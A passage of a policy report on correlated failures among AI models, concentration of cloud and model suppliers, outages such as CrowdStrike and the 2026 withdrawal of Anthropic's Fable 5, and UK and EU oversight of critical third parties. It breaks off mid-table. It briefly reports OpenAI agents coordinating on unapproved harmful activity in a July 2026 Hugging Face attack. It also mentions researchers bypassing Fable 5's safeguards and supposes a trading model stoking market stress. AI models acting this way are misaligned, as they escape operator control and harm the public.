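Two students may fail the same exam question because they copied from each other or because it was difficult. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue that the two 2025 studies did not separate these explanations. They estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty, as psychologists do for exams, and calculated how much agreement to expect from both. The excess agreement then shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it fell slightly below zero. Raghavan and Nikhil Garg had helped raise the concern, Raghavan by proving the hiring result with Kleinberg and Garg by working on the study by Kim and colleagues.

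Jo and colleagues also found a problem with their own correction. The only way to tell that a question is hard is to see that many models get it wrong, so if all the models share a weakness, every question that exposes it will look hard. They tested this with 40 prediction programs of the same type. Compared only with one another, the programs did not seem unusually similar, but their shared errors became visible when they were compared with programs of other types as well. The same thing happened with a group of OpenAI models.

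The cause of the agreement matters less for emergency planning than for science. If every model gets the same question wrong, every organisation that relies on AI to answer it will be wrong too, whether the models share training data or the question is difficult. The cause does matter for choosing a remedy. A second supplier helps only if its model does better on the cases the first one gets wrong. For questions that are hard for all models, an organisation would need trained staff or another source of information.

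In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried a different correction. For each question, they used other models' wrong answers to estimate how often two models would make the same mistake by chance, which accounts for tempting wrong options. They then tested ways to predict which of 38 models would share mistakes. The best predictor came from compressing the models' answers to unrelated chat questions, much as a computer makes a zip file. If two models' answers compress better together than separately, their text has a common structure. Pairs with less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten families of tests, though the link was modest. Groups of five models chosen for having less structure in common gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability.

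A buyer could run this check without seeing inside either model, so it may be a practical way to choose a backup.

### When every model is wrong

Most of these studies compare models two at a time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that such comparisons cannot reveal how often all the models in a group fail together. The table gives an example with three models and four questions.

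| Question | Models that are wrong, case 1 | Models that are wrong, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and C |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | None |

In both cases, each model gets two questions wrong, and each pair of models shares exactly one mistake. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in case 1 and on none in case 2. Similarly, if the banking, health and telecoms regulators compared their records two at a time, they could not tell from the totals whether a single event had struck all three industries.

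Chen tested 67 AI models from 21 developers; the models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%. Statistical models based on the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2% of problems. The gap grew as Chen added more AI models, as one would expect if some problems defeat the whole group. Chen explains the gap with a formula that has the same structure as the beta-factor model, combining a common shock that affects every AI model with separate errors in each.

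The 17 problems may overstate the number of shared failures. The best model scored only 84% on this test, surprisingly low for a leading model in 2026, so some of the problems could have faulty answer keys or grading errors. Chen had already found and corrected one grading fault. The result was similar on a programming test graded by running the code, where 18 models all failed the same 5 of 63 problems, though that is too few to give a precise rate.

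*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested models as judges of other models' answers, found that newer models also shared mistakes across companies. On one test, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. The correlation between different versions of Google's Gemini was about the same, at 0.40, but between a leading model and an open-weight one it was only 0.07. An open-weight model may therefore be a better check on a leading model than a rival company's best model, though it will probably make more mistakes.

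### Updates that reach everyone

These tests measure a model's persistent weaknesses. A faulty update is closer to the shared cause in the ten-sector example, because within days it can change the answers that every customer gets.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, sometimes encouraging their anger or doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

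A few months later, three overlapping faults in the computer systems that ran Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Each fault affected only some requests, and the symptoms varied with the type of computer that handled the request, so the company's engineers took weeks to work out the causes.

Both services kept running, and a customer that saw only its own few odd answers would have had little chance of tracing the cause. But OpenAI could restore an earlier version that worked, and neither fault is known to have disrupted an essential service.

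Many developers let business customers stay on a specific version of a model, which gives them time to test a replacement. That protects them against a bad update but not against a fault in the computers that run every version.

### Fewer mistakes and the cost of variety

If models are becoming both more accurate and more alike, joint failures could become either rarer or more common. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models:

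chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and ρ is 0.3. Both are then wrong on 3.7% of questions. If better models replace them, with error rates of 5% and a ρ of 0.45, both are wrong on 2.4%. The newer models fail together less often even though their errors are more correlated.

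When one of the newer models is wrong, the other is also wrong 48% of the time, up from 37%. Organisations using the newer models would have fewer errors to deal with, but a second model would catch a smaller share of them.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether it helps to combine models from different families, using 15 open-weight models and software that read each model's internal activity to judge whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of reading, pairs from different families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family, 0.26 against 0.36, but they accepted the same false claim almost as often, 8.9% of the time against 9.8%. With another type of reading, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Individual pairs varied much more, from 0.5% to 29%, so buyers would do better to test a particular pair than to rely on the suppliers being different.

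Mixing models can also reduce accuracy if some are weaker. Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models and took a majority vote in each. On a hard test, the vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the best model in the group, because two weak models could outvote a strong one. When Chen compared models of similar quality, three different models beat three attempts by the best one, but only by about three points.

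*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. A vote among 15 models was right 84% of the time, compared with 91% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so that option often won the vote.

A government faces a similar choice between fewer failures overall and fewer joint failures. Suppose the ten sectors replaced their shared model with ten different ones that failed independently but were less reliable, raising each sector's risk of failure from 5% to 8%. The country would have 60% more failures on average, but the chance of five or more at once would fall from 1.5% to about 0.06%. Each sector would be worse off by its own measure, so no sector regulator would have a reason to ask for the change. This comparison overstates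 the benefit of using different models, since real models from different companies do not fail independently.

Organisations could avoid much of this loss by using the best model every day and keeping a different one only as a backup.

### From test questions to services

The 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues measured concerns errors on individual leaderboard questions. The 30% in the ten-sector example is the share of each sector's serious failures that have a common cause, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of it. A wrong answer need not lead to a serious failure, because organisations add their own instructions and data to a model, and staff may catch its mistakes before anyone acts on them. Most errors would also occur at different times, because two hospitals rarely ask the same question on the same day.

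Multiple-choice tests probably understate the risk that every model will fail the same task in offices and hospitals, where most work does not come with a list of options. With only a few options, at least one of many models is likely to hit on the right answer. Chen gave a group of models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. All the models failed ten of the questions when they had to write their own answers, but there was no question they all failed when they had options. A panel of five AI models graded the written answers, and the graders may have shared weaknesses too.

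Forecasting is a little closer to real work, since nobody knows the answer in advance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but it used different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

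The clearest case of many AI systems going wrong together outside a question-and-answer test is probably the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Tieman and Markou note that hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and that few of the agents involved refused. The agents could communicate, so some of their agreement may have come from persuasion rather than from what they had in common. AI systems in ten sectors that use the same model would not normally be able to communicate with each other.

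To estimate the shared part of the risk directly, officials would need records of serious AI failures from several sectors, with the model, version and date of each. They could then count how many had a common cause, as nuclear engineers do for pumps and valves.

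## Incidents that show dependence on a few providers

No government appears to keep records of serious AI failures across sectors. But several large incidents since 2024 show that one company's mistake, or one government's order, can affect many industries within hours. Most of these incidents began with suppliers that the affected organisations had not chosen directly.

### Four layers of suppliers

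An AI tool in a public service depends on four layers of technology. Staff use an application, such as a program that drafts letters. The application sends requests to a model, the model runs on a cloud company's computers, and those computers contain specialised chips. A ministry usually has a contract only with the firm that sells the application. That firm buys access to the model from the model's developer or from a cloud company that resells it.

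Suppose three ministries each buy an AI tool from a different software firm.

| Ministry | Software firm | Model | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Firm A | Model 1 | Cloud X |
| Justice | Firm B | Model 1 | Cloud X |
| Transport | Firm C | Model 2 | Cloud X |

If the developer withdraws Model 1, the health and justice ministries lose their tools on the same day, and if Cloud X fails, all three ministries lose theirs. Each ministry sees only one supplier, which no other ministry uses, so the government seems to have spread its risk more than it has.

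Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. If each ministry counts as a third of the market, the index is about 3,300 for the software firms, 5,600 for the models and 10,000 for the cloud.

A second contract with Firm C would protect the health ministry if Model 1 disappeared, but not if Cloud X failed. Running Model 1 on a second cloud would cover a Cloud X failure, but not the loss of the model. The ministry can't choose between these backups without knowing which suppliers both firms use.

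Data protection law helps a little. A British supplier that handles personal data for a ministry needs the ministry's permission before passing the data to another company, so the health ministry might learn which developer Firm A uses. But some tools handle no personal data, and nobody has to compare the health ministry's information with the justice ministry's.

*When digital systems fail* (2026), a report by telecoms and disaster specialists from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) and its partners, describes the same problem in other infrastructure. In its scenario of a severe heatwave, data centres struggle to stay cool, the electricity grid operator makes short local power cuts, and mobile networks slow down. Each event stays below the alert threshold for its own system, so nobody declares an emergency or brings the sectors together. The scenario is invented, though based on past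 events, so it shows how such a failure could happen but not how likely it is.

### How concentrated each layer is

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design. The United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing, according to an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI that Nolan (2026) cites in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. A break in the chip supply would cause harm slowly, because chips already in data centres would keep working, whereas a failure at a cloud or model provider can stop a service within minutes.

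The best figures are for the cloud. In its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services each had 30% to 40% of the market for cloud infrastructure in 2024, while Google had 5% to 10%. Even the lowest of these shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines.

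The two leaders' combined share was therefore between 60% and 80%, compared with the 70% to 90% that the Chronic Risks Analysis gives for 2023. This doesn't show that concentration fell, because the ranges overlap and the CMA's market covered the UK and the European Economic Area together. The CMA expects the two companies to keep their lead.

Fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider each year. The CMA attributes this to the fees providers charge for moving data out, differences between their systems, and staff skills that don't transfer. Large customers are more likely to use several providers but still spend most of their money with one. An organisation that needs months to move can use a rival cloud as an emergency backup only if it has already set up its systems there.

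The CMA's inquiry group recommended that its board give priority to investigating whether Microsoft and AWS should face special rules in the cloud market. In March 2026 the board decided against this for the time being, according to *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, an article by the law firm Macfarlanes. The CMA instead monitored the companies' promises to make switching easier, and in October it said they could do more, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

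These are remedies for weak competition. To illustrate the harm, the CMA calculated that prices 5% above a competitive level would cost UK customers about £500 million a year. Even with low prices and easy switching, most hospitals could still end up on the same cloud if it was the best one.

The evidence about models is weaker, because most published market shares come from investors and vendors. As a cruder measure, none of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied hosts a developer of the most advanced models. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train general-purpose models, but with less computing power than the threshold the study took from California's law. Most countries therefore depend on models whose developers they can't license.

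The CMA found that Microsoft had significant market power in several products, including Windows, its database software and its office programs, because customers were unable or unwilling to switch. In October 2026 it proposed special rules for Microsoft's business software. An AI assistant built into office programs could reach many ministries without any of them separately deciding to buy it.

The layers also overlap, since Microsoft, AWS and Google all rent out AI computing, sell AI services and have partnerships with model developers. A government that counted only its cloud contracts could miss its dependence on the same company for models or software.

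### Outages caused by one company's mistake

The table lists five outages and one withdrawal by government order.

| Incident | Cause | Duration | Among those affected | Who led the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Faulty update to security software | Update withdrawn after 78 minutes, but repairs took days | Airlines, hospitals, GP surgeries, banks, broadcasters | CrowdStrike and Microsoft; the Cabinet Office's emergency committee coordinated in the UK |
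| OpenAI, 10 June 2025 | Routine update that disconnected servers | More than ten hours | ChatGPT users and companies that build on OpenAI's models | OpenAI |
| AWS, 20 October 2025 | Fault in the automatic system for internet addresses | About 15 hours | Banks, the UK tax authority, messaging apps | AWS |
| Microsoft Azure, 29 October 2025 | Mistaken change to settings | More than eight hours | Airlines, retailers, the Scottish Parliament | Microsoft |
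| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Oversized file that crashed its machines | About three hours for most traffic | ChatGPT, Claude, the social network X | Cloudflare |
| Anthropic, 12 June to 1 July 2026 | US government order | 19 days | Customers of two models | The US Commerce Department and Anthropic |

In the five outages, the company that caused the fault also repaired it. Governments could help hospitals and airports cope with the effects, but they could not fix the cause.

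The CrowdStrike outage, which prompted the "digital resilience failure" entry in the UK register, shows that a provider's market share can be a poor guide to the harm its failure would cause. Microsoft estimated that the faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1% of Windows computers. But CrowdStrike's customers were mostly large organisations, many of which ran essential services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and many English GP surgeries couldn't open patients' records. The company withdrew the update quickly, but computers that couldn't start couldn't receive the correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand.

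AI companies have an advantage here because their models run on central computers, so engineers can often restore service for everyone at once. That advantage was limited in OpenAI's June 2025 outage, when an update cut many servers off from the network and engineers had to bring them back before service could recover. At the outage's worst point, about a third of ChatGPT requests failed.

The AWS fault started in a group of data centres in Virginia. An error in the records that direct traffic to one of its databases stopped other AWS services that relied on that database, and the outage affected customers of Lloyds Bank in Britain. Nine days later Microsoft's cloud failed for an unrelated reason. Organisations that used both clouds could have kept working through each outage only if their systems could run on either one.

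The Cloudflare outage is the most relevant to AI. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. When it failed, people had trouble reaching both ChatGPT and Claude, although rival companies had built the two models and ran them on separate computers. Someone who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both. The three-ministries example would need a fifth column for the network between the cloud and the user.

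### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, around 50 organisations according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

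Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, the company received a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It kept its other models running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the export controls the US government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

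The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software weaknesses. Anthropic later wrote that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses. One member of the House of Lords defended the US decision, pointing out that it was a response to a security flaw and that American companies had lost access too.

Anthropic trained an additional filter, which it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), though customers who bought it through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft waited slightly longer. Mythos 5 had already returned for some US organisations on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access for its partners, including those abroad.

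The restored service was slightly different. The new filter blocked harmless requests during ordinary programming more often, and Anthropic redirected blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Some users said the model's performance had declined, according to *Fable’s return and fallout*. An organisation that had tested its tools on the original version would have needed to test them again.

Anthropic sold Fable 5 through three large clouds as well as its own platform. Having several sellers would have helped in a cloud outage, but it made no difference here because the order applied to the model on all four.

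### Who lost access outside the United States

Nolan reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* also lists financial firms and government researchers who had built the model into their work among those affected.

Neither account names a hospital or describes harm to a patient. The model had been available for only three days, so few organisations can have come to rely on it, and most could have gone back to the model they used the week before. The people worst affected may have been those who had just moved their work to Fable 5 and security teams using Mythos 5 to find software flaws.

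India was Anthropic's second-largest market, according to *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026). The day after the US order, *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026) reported "no direct impact yet" in India, but Indians were soon discussing a fund of 500 billion rupees a year (about US$5 billion) for domestic AI.

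The European Union's cybersecurity agency had become the first EU body with access to a Mythos model only at the start of June, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*. Wider European access was uncertain even before the order. The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* described talks between the European Commission and Anthropic that had stalled for weeks. A public body can therefore lack a model because a government has cut it off or because a company hasn't yet agreed to supply it.

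The British response was mainly diplomatic. The prime minister's office reportedly asked the White House for an exemption, and a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. In the House of Lords on 16 June, a minister said the government was in touch with Washington and monitoring the situation. She also repeated that sector regulators best understood the risks of AI in their industries.

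A health regulator could have found out which hospitals had lost a tool, but it couldn't have restored the model or negotiated with the US Commerce Department. Someone in government would have needed to list the effects in every sector for the diplomats. No department appears to have published such a list, though officials may have made one privately.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the episode to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when critical infrastructure depends on a single provider. The comparison fits in one respect, because banks that looked sound individually in 2008 relied on the same markets. But this episode did far less harm, and customers could switch to another model from Anthropic or a competitor.

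### How much a single withdrawal can say about the next one

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop handling Italians' data, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The users' own government made that decision and could weigh the effects on its citizens, whereas the people in Britain and India who lost access in 2026 had no say in the decision that cut them off.

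The June order shows that a developer's home government can shut off a leading model worldwide, but it gives almost no information about how often this will happen. If such shutoffs occurred at a constant rate, one in the four years since ChatGPT's release would give a 95% confidence interval from about one in 160 years to more than one a year. The rate is also unlikely to be constant, because the US government is still deciding how to control advanced models.

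The lower of those rates would fall in band 3 of the UK's five-year likelihood scale, and the higher in band 5. Officials would have to rely on judgement about American policy, as they do when they assess the intentions of hostile states.

The harm is just as hard to extrapolate. A European Central Bank study found that 70% of the firms it surveyed used AI, but only 7% of euro area firms used it intensively, PYMNTS reports. If many more firms cut staff and retire older software, a withdrawal of the same length could do much more damage. It could also do less if firms respond to the June episode by keeping a tested alternative.

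ITU's report warns that continuity plans often assume people can return to manual work even when they no longer have the skills. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem by training pilots to fly without satellite navigation. A hospital could similarly have staff write up notes without AI one day a month. It would lose some of the time the tool saves, but its staff would keep the skill.

### The case for large providers

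Relying on a large provider can still be the safer choice. The biggest cloud companies have lower average costs than smaller ones, and their customers told the CMA that using them has advantages over running their own equipment. This is only indirect evidence of reliability, but the length of the outages supports the same conclusion. A customer that lost service for the full 15 hours of the AWS failure was without it for 0.17% of the year. An organisation running its own servers would have had to keep them working more than 99.8% of the time to do better, and many small hospitals and councils would struggle to do that.

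The drawback is that all the customers lose those hours at the same time and can't help one another. As with models, an organisation could use the large provider every day and keep a smaller, separate system for the few tasks that can't wait. Emergency dispatch needs such a system more than newsletter drafting does.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight model gives an organisation a copy that no supplier can switch off. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders who signed a letter against the June order noted that Kimi 2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, remained available. According to Anthropic's tests, Kimi could also find the software weaknesses that had led to the order, so it seems to have been a good enough substitute for that task, at least. Anthropic had a reason to emphasise the similarity, because it was trying to show that Fable 5 was no more dangerous than its rivals.

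An organisation that keeps an open model as a fallback needs the hardware and engineers to run it. Models in the Kimi K2 family have about a trillion adjustable numbers, so even a compressed copy needs a server with several of the most expensive AI chips. The organisation must also check that its instructions and data work with the second model. If it runs the copy on a rented cloud, it is protected against the withdrawal of a model but still depends on the cloud company. The origin of the model can matter too. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that Britain should not rely on Chinese open models.

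Smaller models would reduce the expense. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, argues that Europe should develop efficient models for smaller data centres instead of matching the largest American systems. She questions whether a gap of a few percentage points justifies the cost of a race. Her argument seems right for a backup, which only has to do essential work adequately for a few weeks. It is less convincing for cyber defence, where an attacker with a better model may find flaws that the defender misses.

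Governments have mostly responded with plans to build more at home. Just before the order, the European Commission had proposed a law to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. But Nolan reports that only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

British ministers committed £1.6 billion to domestic AI, including £1.1 billion for hardware. A minister told the Lords that sovereignty meant having "leverage over key parts of the value chain", with technologies that other countries can't do without. Such leverage might discourage a foreign government from cutting off Britain's access to AI, but it would not keep a hospital's tool working if access were cut.

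Tarassenko proposed that the Alan Turing Institute lead a team to train a national model for millions of pounds instead of billions. It would be cheaper for the government to run an existing open-weight model as a shared backup for public services, on computers separate from the large clouds. Each hospital would have to test its tools with the backup but wouldn't need its own servers. Officials would have to buy enough computing capacity for many services to switch to the backup on the same day, and most of that capacity would be idle in normal times unless researchers could use it.

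## What financial supervisors see, and where their view stops

Banks rely on the same cloud services and AI models as hospitals and ministries, but they also have supervisors whose job is to watch the industry as a whole. Hacker and colleagues trace the idea of systemic risk to banking crises. In the 1930s, the failure of one local bank could set off failures at others, and in 2008 losses spread along chains of institutions and markets. In a widely cited definition, systemic risk is the chance that an entire system breaks down, rather than just one of its parts.

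In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. Two regulators supervise individual firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank, checks that banks and insurers are sound, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) checks how firms treat customers and behave in markets. If a duty to protect a whole system is enough to make an authority notice shared AI hazards, the Committee should have noticed them.

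### Common models, herding and reliance on suppliers

The Bank of England's April 2025 review of AI, *Financial Stability in Focus*, starts from the point that even well-run firms can together endanger the financial system, because each lacks the information or the incentive to consider what the others are doing.

The committee's first concern is lending and insurance. If many firms build on the same open-source components or data, an unnoticed error could lead them all to misjudge the same risks. They would lend too cheaply to the wrong borrowers, take losses at about the same time and then cut back on lending. The committee compares this with the years before 2008, when many institutions mispriced the same kinds of debt.

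Suppose ten lenders each misjudge their future losses by about £1 billion. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and some too low, so they partly cancel out, and the typical error for the industry is about £3.2 billion (£1 billion times the square root of ten). If all ten use a model with the same flaw, the errors add up to about £10 billion. A supervisor who inspected the lenders one at a time would find an error of about £1 billion at each in both cases.

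The second concern is herding, in which many traders make the same bet. If they use similar models or data, they may all try to sell when prices fall, which pushes prices down further. The committee also considers the possibility that a trading model with enough freedom might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely.

The evidence for herding is mixed. High-frequency traders and quantitative hedge funds mostly build their own models, and their experiments suggest that no single technique beats the rest, so their approaches still vary. AI could also help firms manage their risks better, or help fund managers offer more customised products, which would make markets less uniform.

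The third concern is the supply of AI, since financial firms generally rent their large language models. The committee warns that if customer services came to depend heavily on rented models, an outage of one or a few models could leave many firms unable to deliver vital services such as urgent payments. This is very close to the scenario missing from the national risk register, but the committee considers it only for finance.

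A year later, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the committee still concluded that firms did not yet seem to use the most advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk. She added that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and that the committee had asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets.

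The Bank also monitors risks that could arise even if no AI model fails. Technology companies are borrowing more to build AI infrastructure, so a sharp fall in the value of AI companies could hurt lenders. AI could also harm software companies that have borrowed heavily.

### What the supervisors can't measure

Much of this is reasoning about what could happen. The committee's main data on what is happening come from a survey of financial firms that the Bank and the FCA run every two years. In the 2024 survey, 72% of firms were using or planned to use AI to improve internal processes, and 64% to detect fraud. About 55% of reported uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

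The committee acknowledges gaps in its information. AI is an input to many processes inside a firm, so its effects may not appear in the data supervisors normally use, such as market prices and measures of firms' financial strength. The survey underrepresented some parts of the industry. The committee listed AI incident reports as a possible future source, and wrote that it would be important to learn about near misses too. It also expected small, specialised AI suppliers to be hard to identify.

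About half the firms in the survey said they only partly understood the AI they used, so a survey may miss shared models hidden inside the software they buy.

The surveys also come only every two years. When Breeden wrote in April, the latest full one was from 2024, and the next was due in 2026. Supervisors fill the gap by questioning the firms they regulate, holding round tables and talking to traders outside their legal reach. In May 2025 the Bank and the FCA set up the AI Consortium, a group of public and private bodies that is studying concentration among model suppliers and how AI might make trouble spread faster in markets. It planned to report in 2026.

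Other countries are doing similar work. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across the G20 countries, published a report, with contributions from the Bank, on monitoring AI adoption and the weaknesses it creates. According to Breeden, the board's priorities for 2026 included sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI.

Supervisors may have some of the same weaknesses they look for. The Bank has given its staff off-the-shelf AI assistants, and the Prudential Regulation Authority is exploring language models that could extract information for supervisors. Because AI models tend to overrate the work of similar models, a supervisor's assistant might overlook an error in a bank's documents if the bank's assistant ran on the same model.

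### The call for an AI stress test

The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, thought this was too passive. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), it accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. It wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, and the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026.

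Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reports that all three bodies rejected this criticism and replied that existing rules already apply to AI. The Treasury was gathering evidence for its first designations. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA pointed to its work with industry, including a service that lets firms experiment with AI on real data, and to a review of how AI will change retail finance into the 2030s. The FCA also wrote that AI's effect on the country's cyber resilience needs a response across the whole system, well beyond its own industry.

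In a stress test, a supervisor writes a severe scenario, each firm estimates how it would be affected, and the supervisor combines the estimates. A test for AI could take several forms, depending on the hazard.

- **A fall in asset prices.** Firms calculate their losses if AI companies lose much of their value. This is closest to an ordinary stress test.
- **Herding.** Firms report what they would buy and sell in a crisis, and the supervisor checks whether enough buyers would be left. The Bank has already run an exercise of this kind for markets in general, because firms may not allow for the effect of everyone selling at once.
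- **Loss of a model.** Firms show whether they could keep important services going for a set period without a particular supplier.
- **Wrong answers.** Firms are told that a model has been misjudging borrowers for six months, and must find the affected loans and estimate the losses.

The third form shows why somebody has to combine the answers. Suppose three banks rent the same model, and each plans to switch to the same rival if it fails. If each bank would need 40% of the rival's spare computing capacity, each plan works on its own, but together the banks would need 120%. At least one bank would be left without a service, and none of them could discover this from its own records.

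In her April reply, Breeden agreed that AI stress tests are valuable but did not report any completed ones. The Bank was developing scenarios for how AI might affect the economy and markets, so that its ordinary stress tests would cover a wide enough range of outcomes. It was also working to add AI to its tests of how firms handle cyber attacks and breakdowns, and was developing simulations with foreign authorities of when AI trading agents would herd.

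A joint taskforce of financial firms and public bodies had gone a little further by publishing two severe cyber attack scenarios for firms to test themselves against. Both involve criminals who use AI, as do the examples in the national risk register, and neither covers a bank losing a model that had worked well.

The Bank's caution is reasonable for lending and trading, where advanced AI still plays a small part and a test would depend heavily on guesses. It is less convincing for a test of losing access to a model. That test requires only a list of which services use which supplier, not an estimate of how AI will develop, and compiling the list would fill one of the gaps in the data.

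### How Britain designates a critical third party

The Bank's committee began monitoring financial firms' reliance on outside suppliers in 2017, and in 2021 it concluded that dependence on a few of them could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw them directly. Parliament gave regulators that power in 2023, the rules took effect in January 2025, and the Treasury designated the first suppliers for oversight in July 2026. Even with a body responsible for the whole financial system, five years passed between a clear warning and the first designations.

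The Treasury sets out the steps in HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024).

1. The Bank, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA recommend a supplier. The Treasury can also act without a recommendation.
2. If the Treasury sees merit in the case, it writes to the company, which usually has three months to respond. The Treasury must consult the regulators and can consult other departments.
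3. The Treasury applies the legal test, which is whether a failure in the supplier's services, or a disruption to them, could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how important the services are to essential activities, and how many financial firms use them and of what type.
4. The Treasury decides, usually within another three months, and makes the designation by regulations that Parliament does not debate.

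The three regulators then oversee the supplier jointly. They can demand information, investigate, and make and enforce rules. Designated suppliers must follow six fundamental rules similar to the general principles for financial firms, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. The regulators also want suppliers to tell their financial customers promptly about problems. Banks remain responsible for managing risks from their own suppliers.

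The first four critical third parties were the European arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, and the British arm of Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so ministers have met the committee's demand to designate cloud companies but not its demand to designate AI companies.

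Under the legal test for designation, the Treasury would struggle to argue that losing one AI developer would threaten financial stability if the Bank believes that advanced AI does not yet threaten it. But designation takes about six months from the regulators' recommendation, so if banks adopted AI agents quickly, they could come to depend on a developer before it was designated.

Some AI may already be covered, because Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell AI models through their clouds. The Treasury designates whole companies, but the regulators oversee only the services that matter to the financial system. The Treasury lists these services in its letter to the company, and the regulators can change the list later. The Treasury's public announcements don't make clear whether the list includes any AI models.

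The Treasury also designated BlackRock, which sells Aladdin, software that other financial institutions use to manage investments. It was therefore willing to designate a supplier of a shared decision-making tool as well as companies that rent out computers. A supplier of a widely used AI model would be a similar case. But the test for designation refers to a failure or disruption in providing a service, and it is unclear whether a model that runs normally but gives wrong answers has failed in that sense.

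### The European version

The European Union takes the same approach in its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets make the designations themselves. On 18 November 2025 they named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg, IBM, Accenture, Orange and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* and National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

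| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The Treasury, usually on the regulators' advice | The three EU financial authorities |
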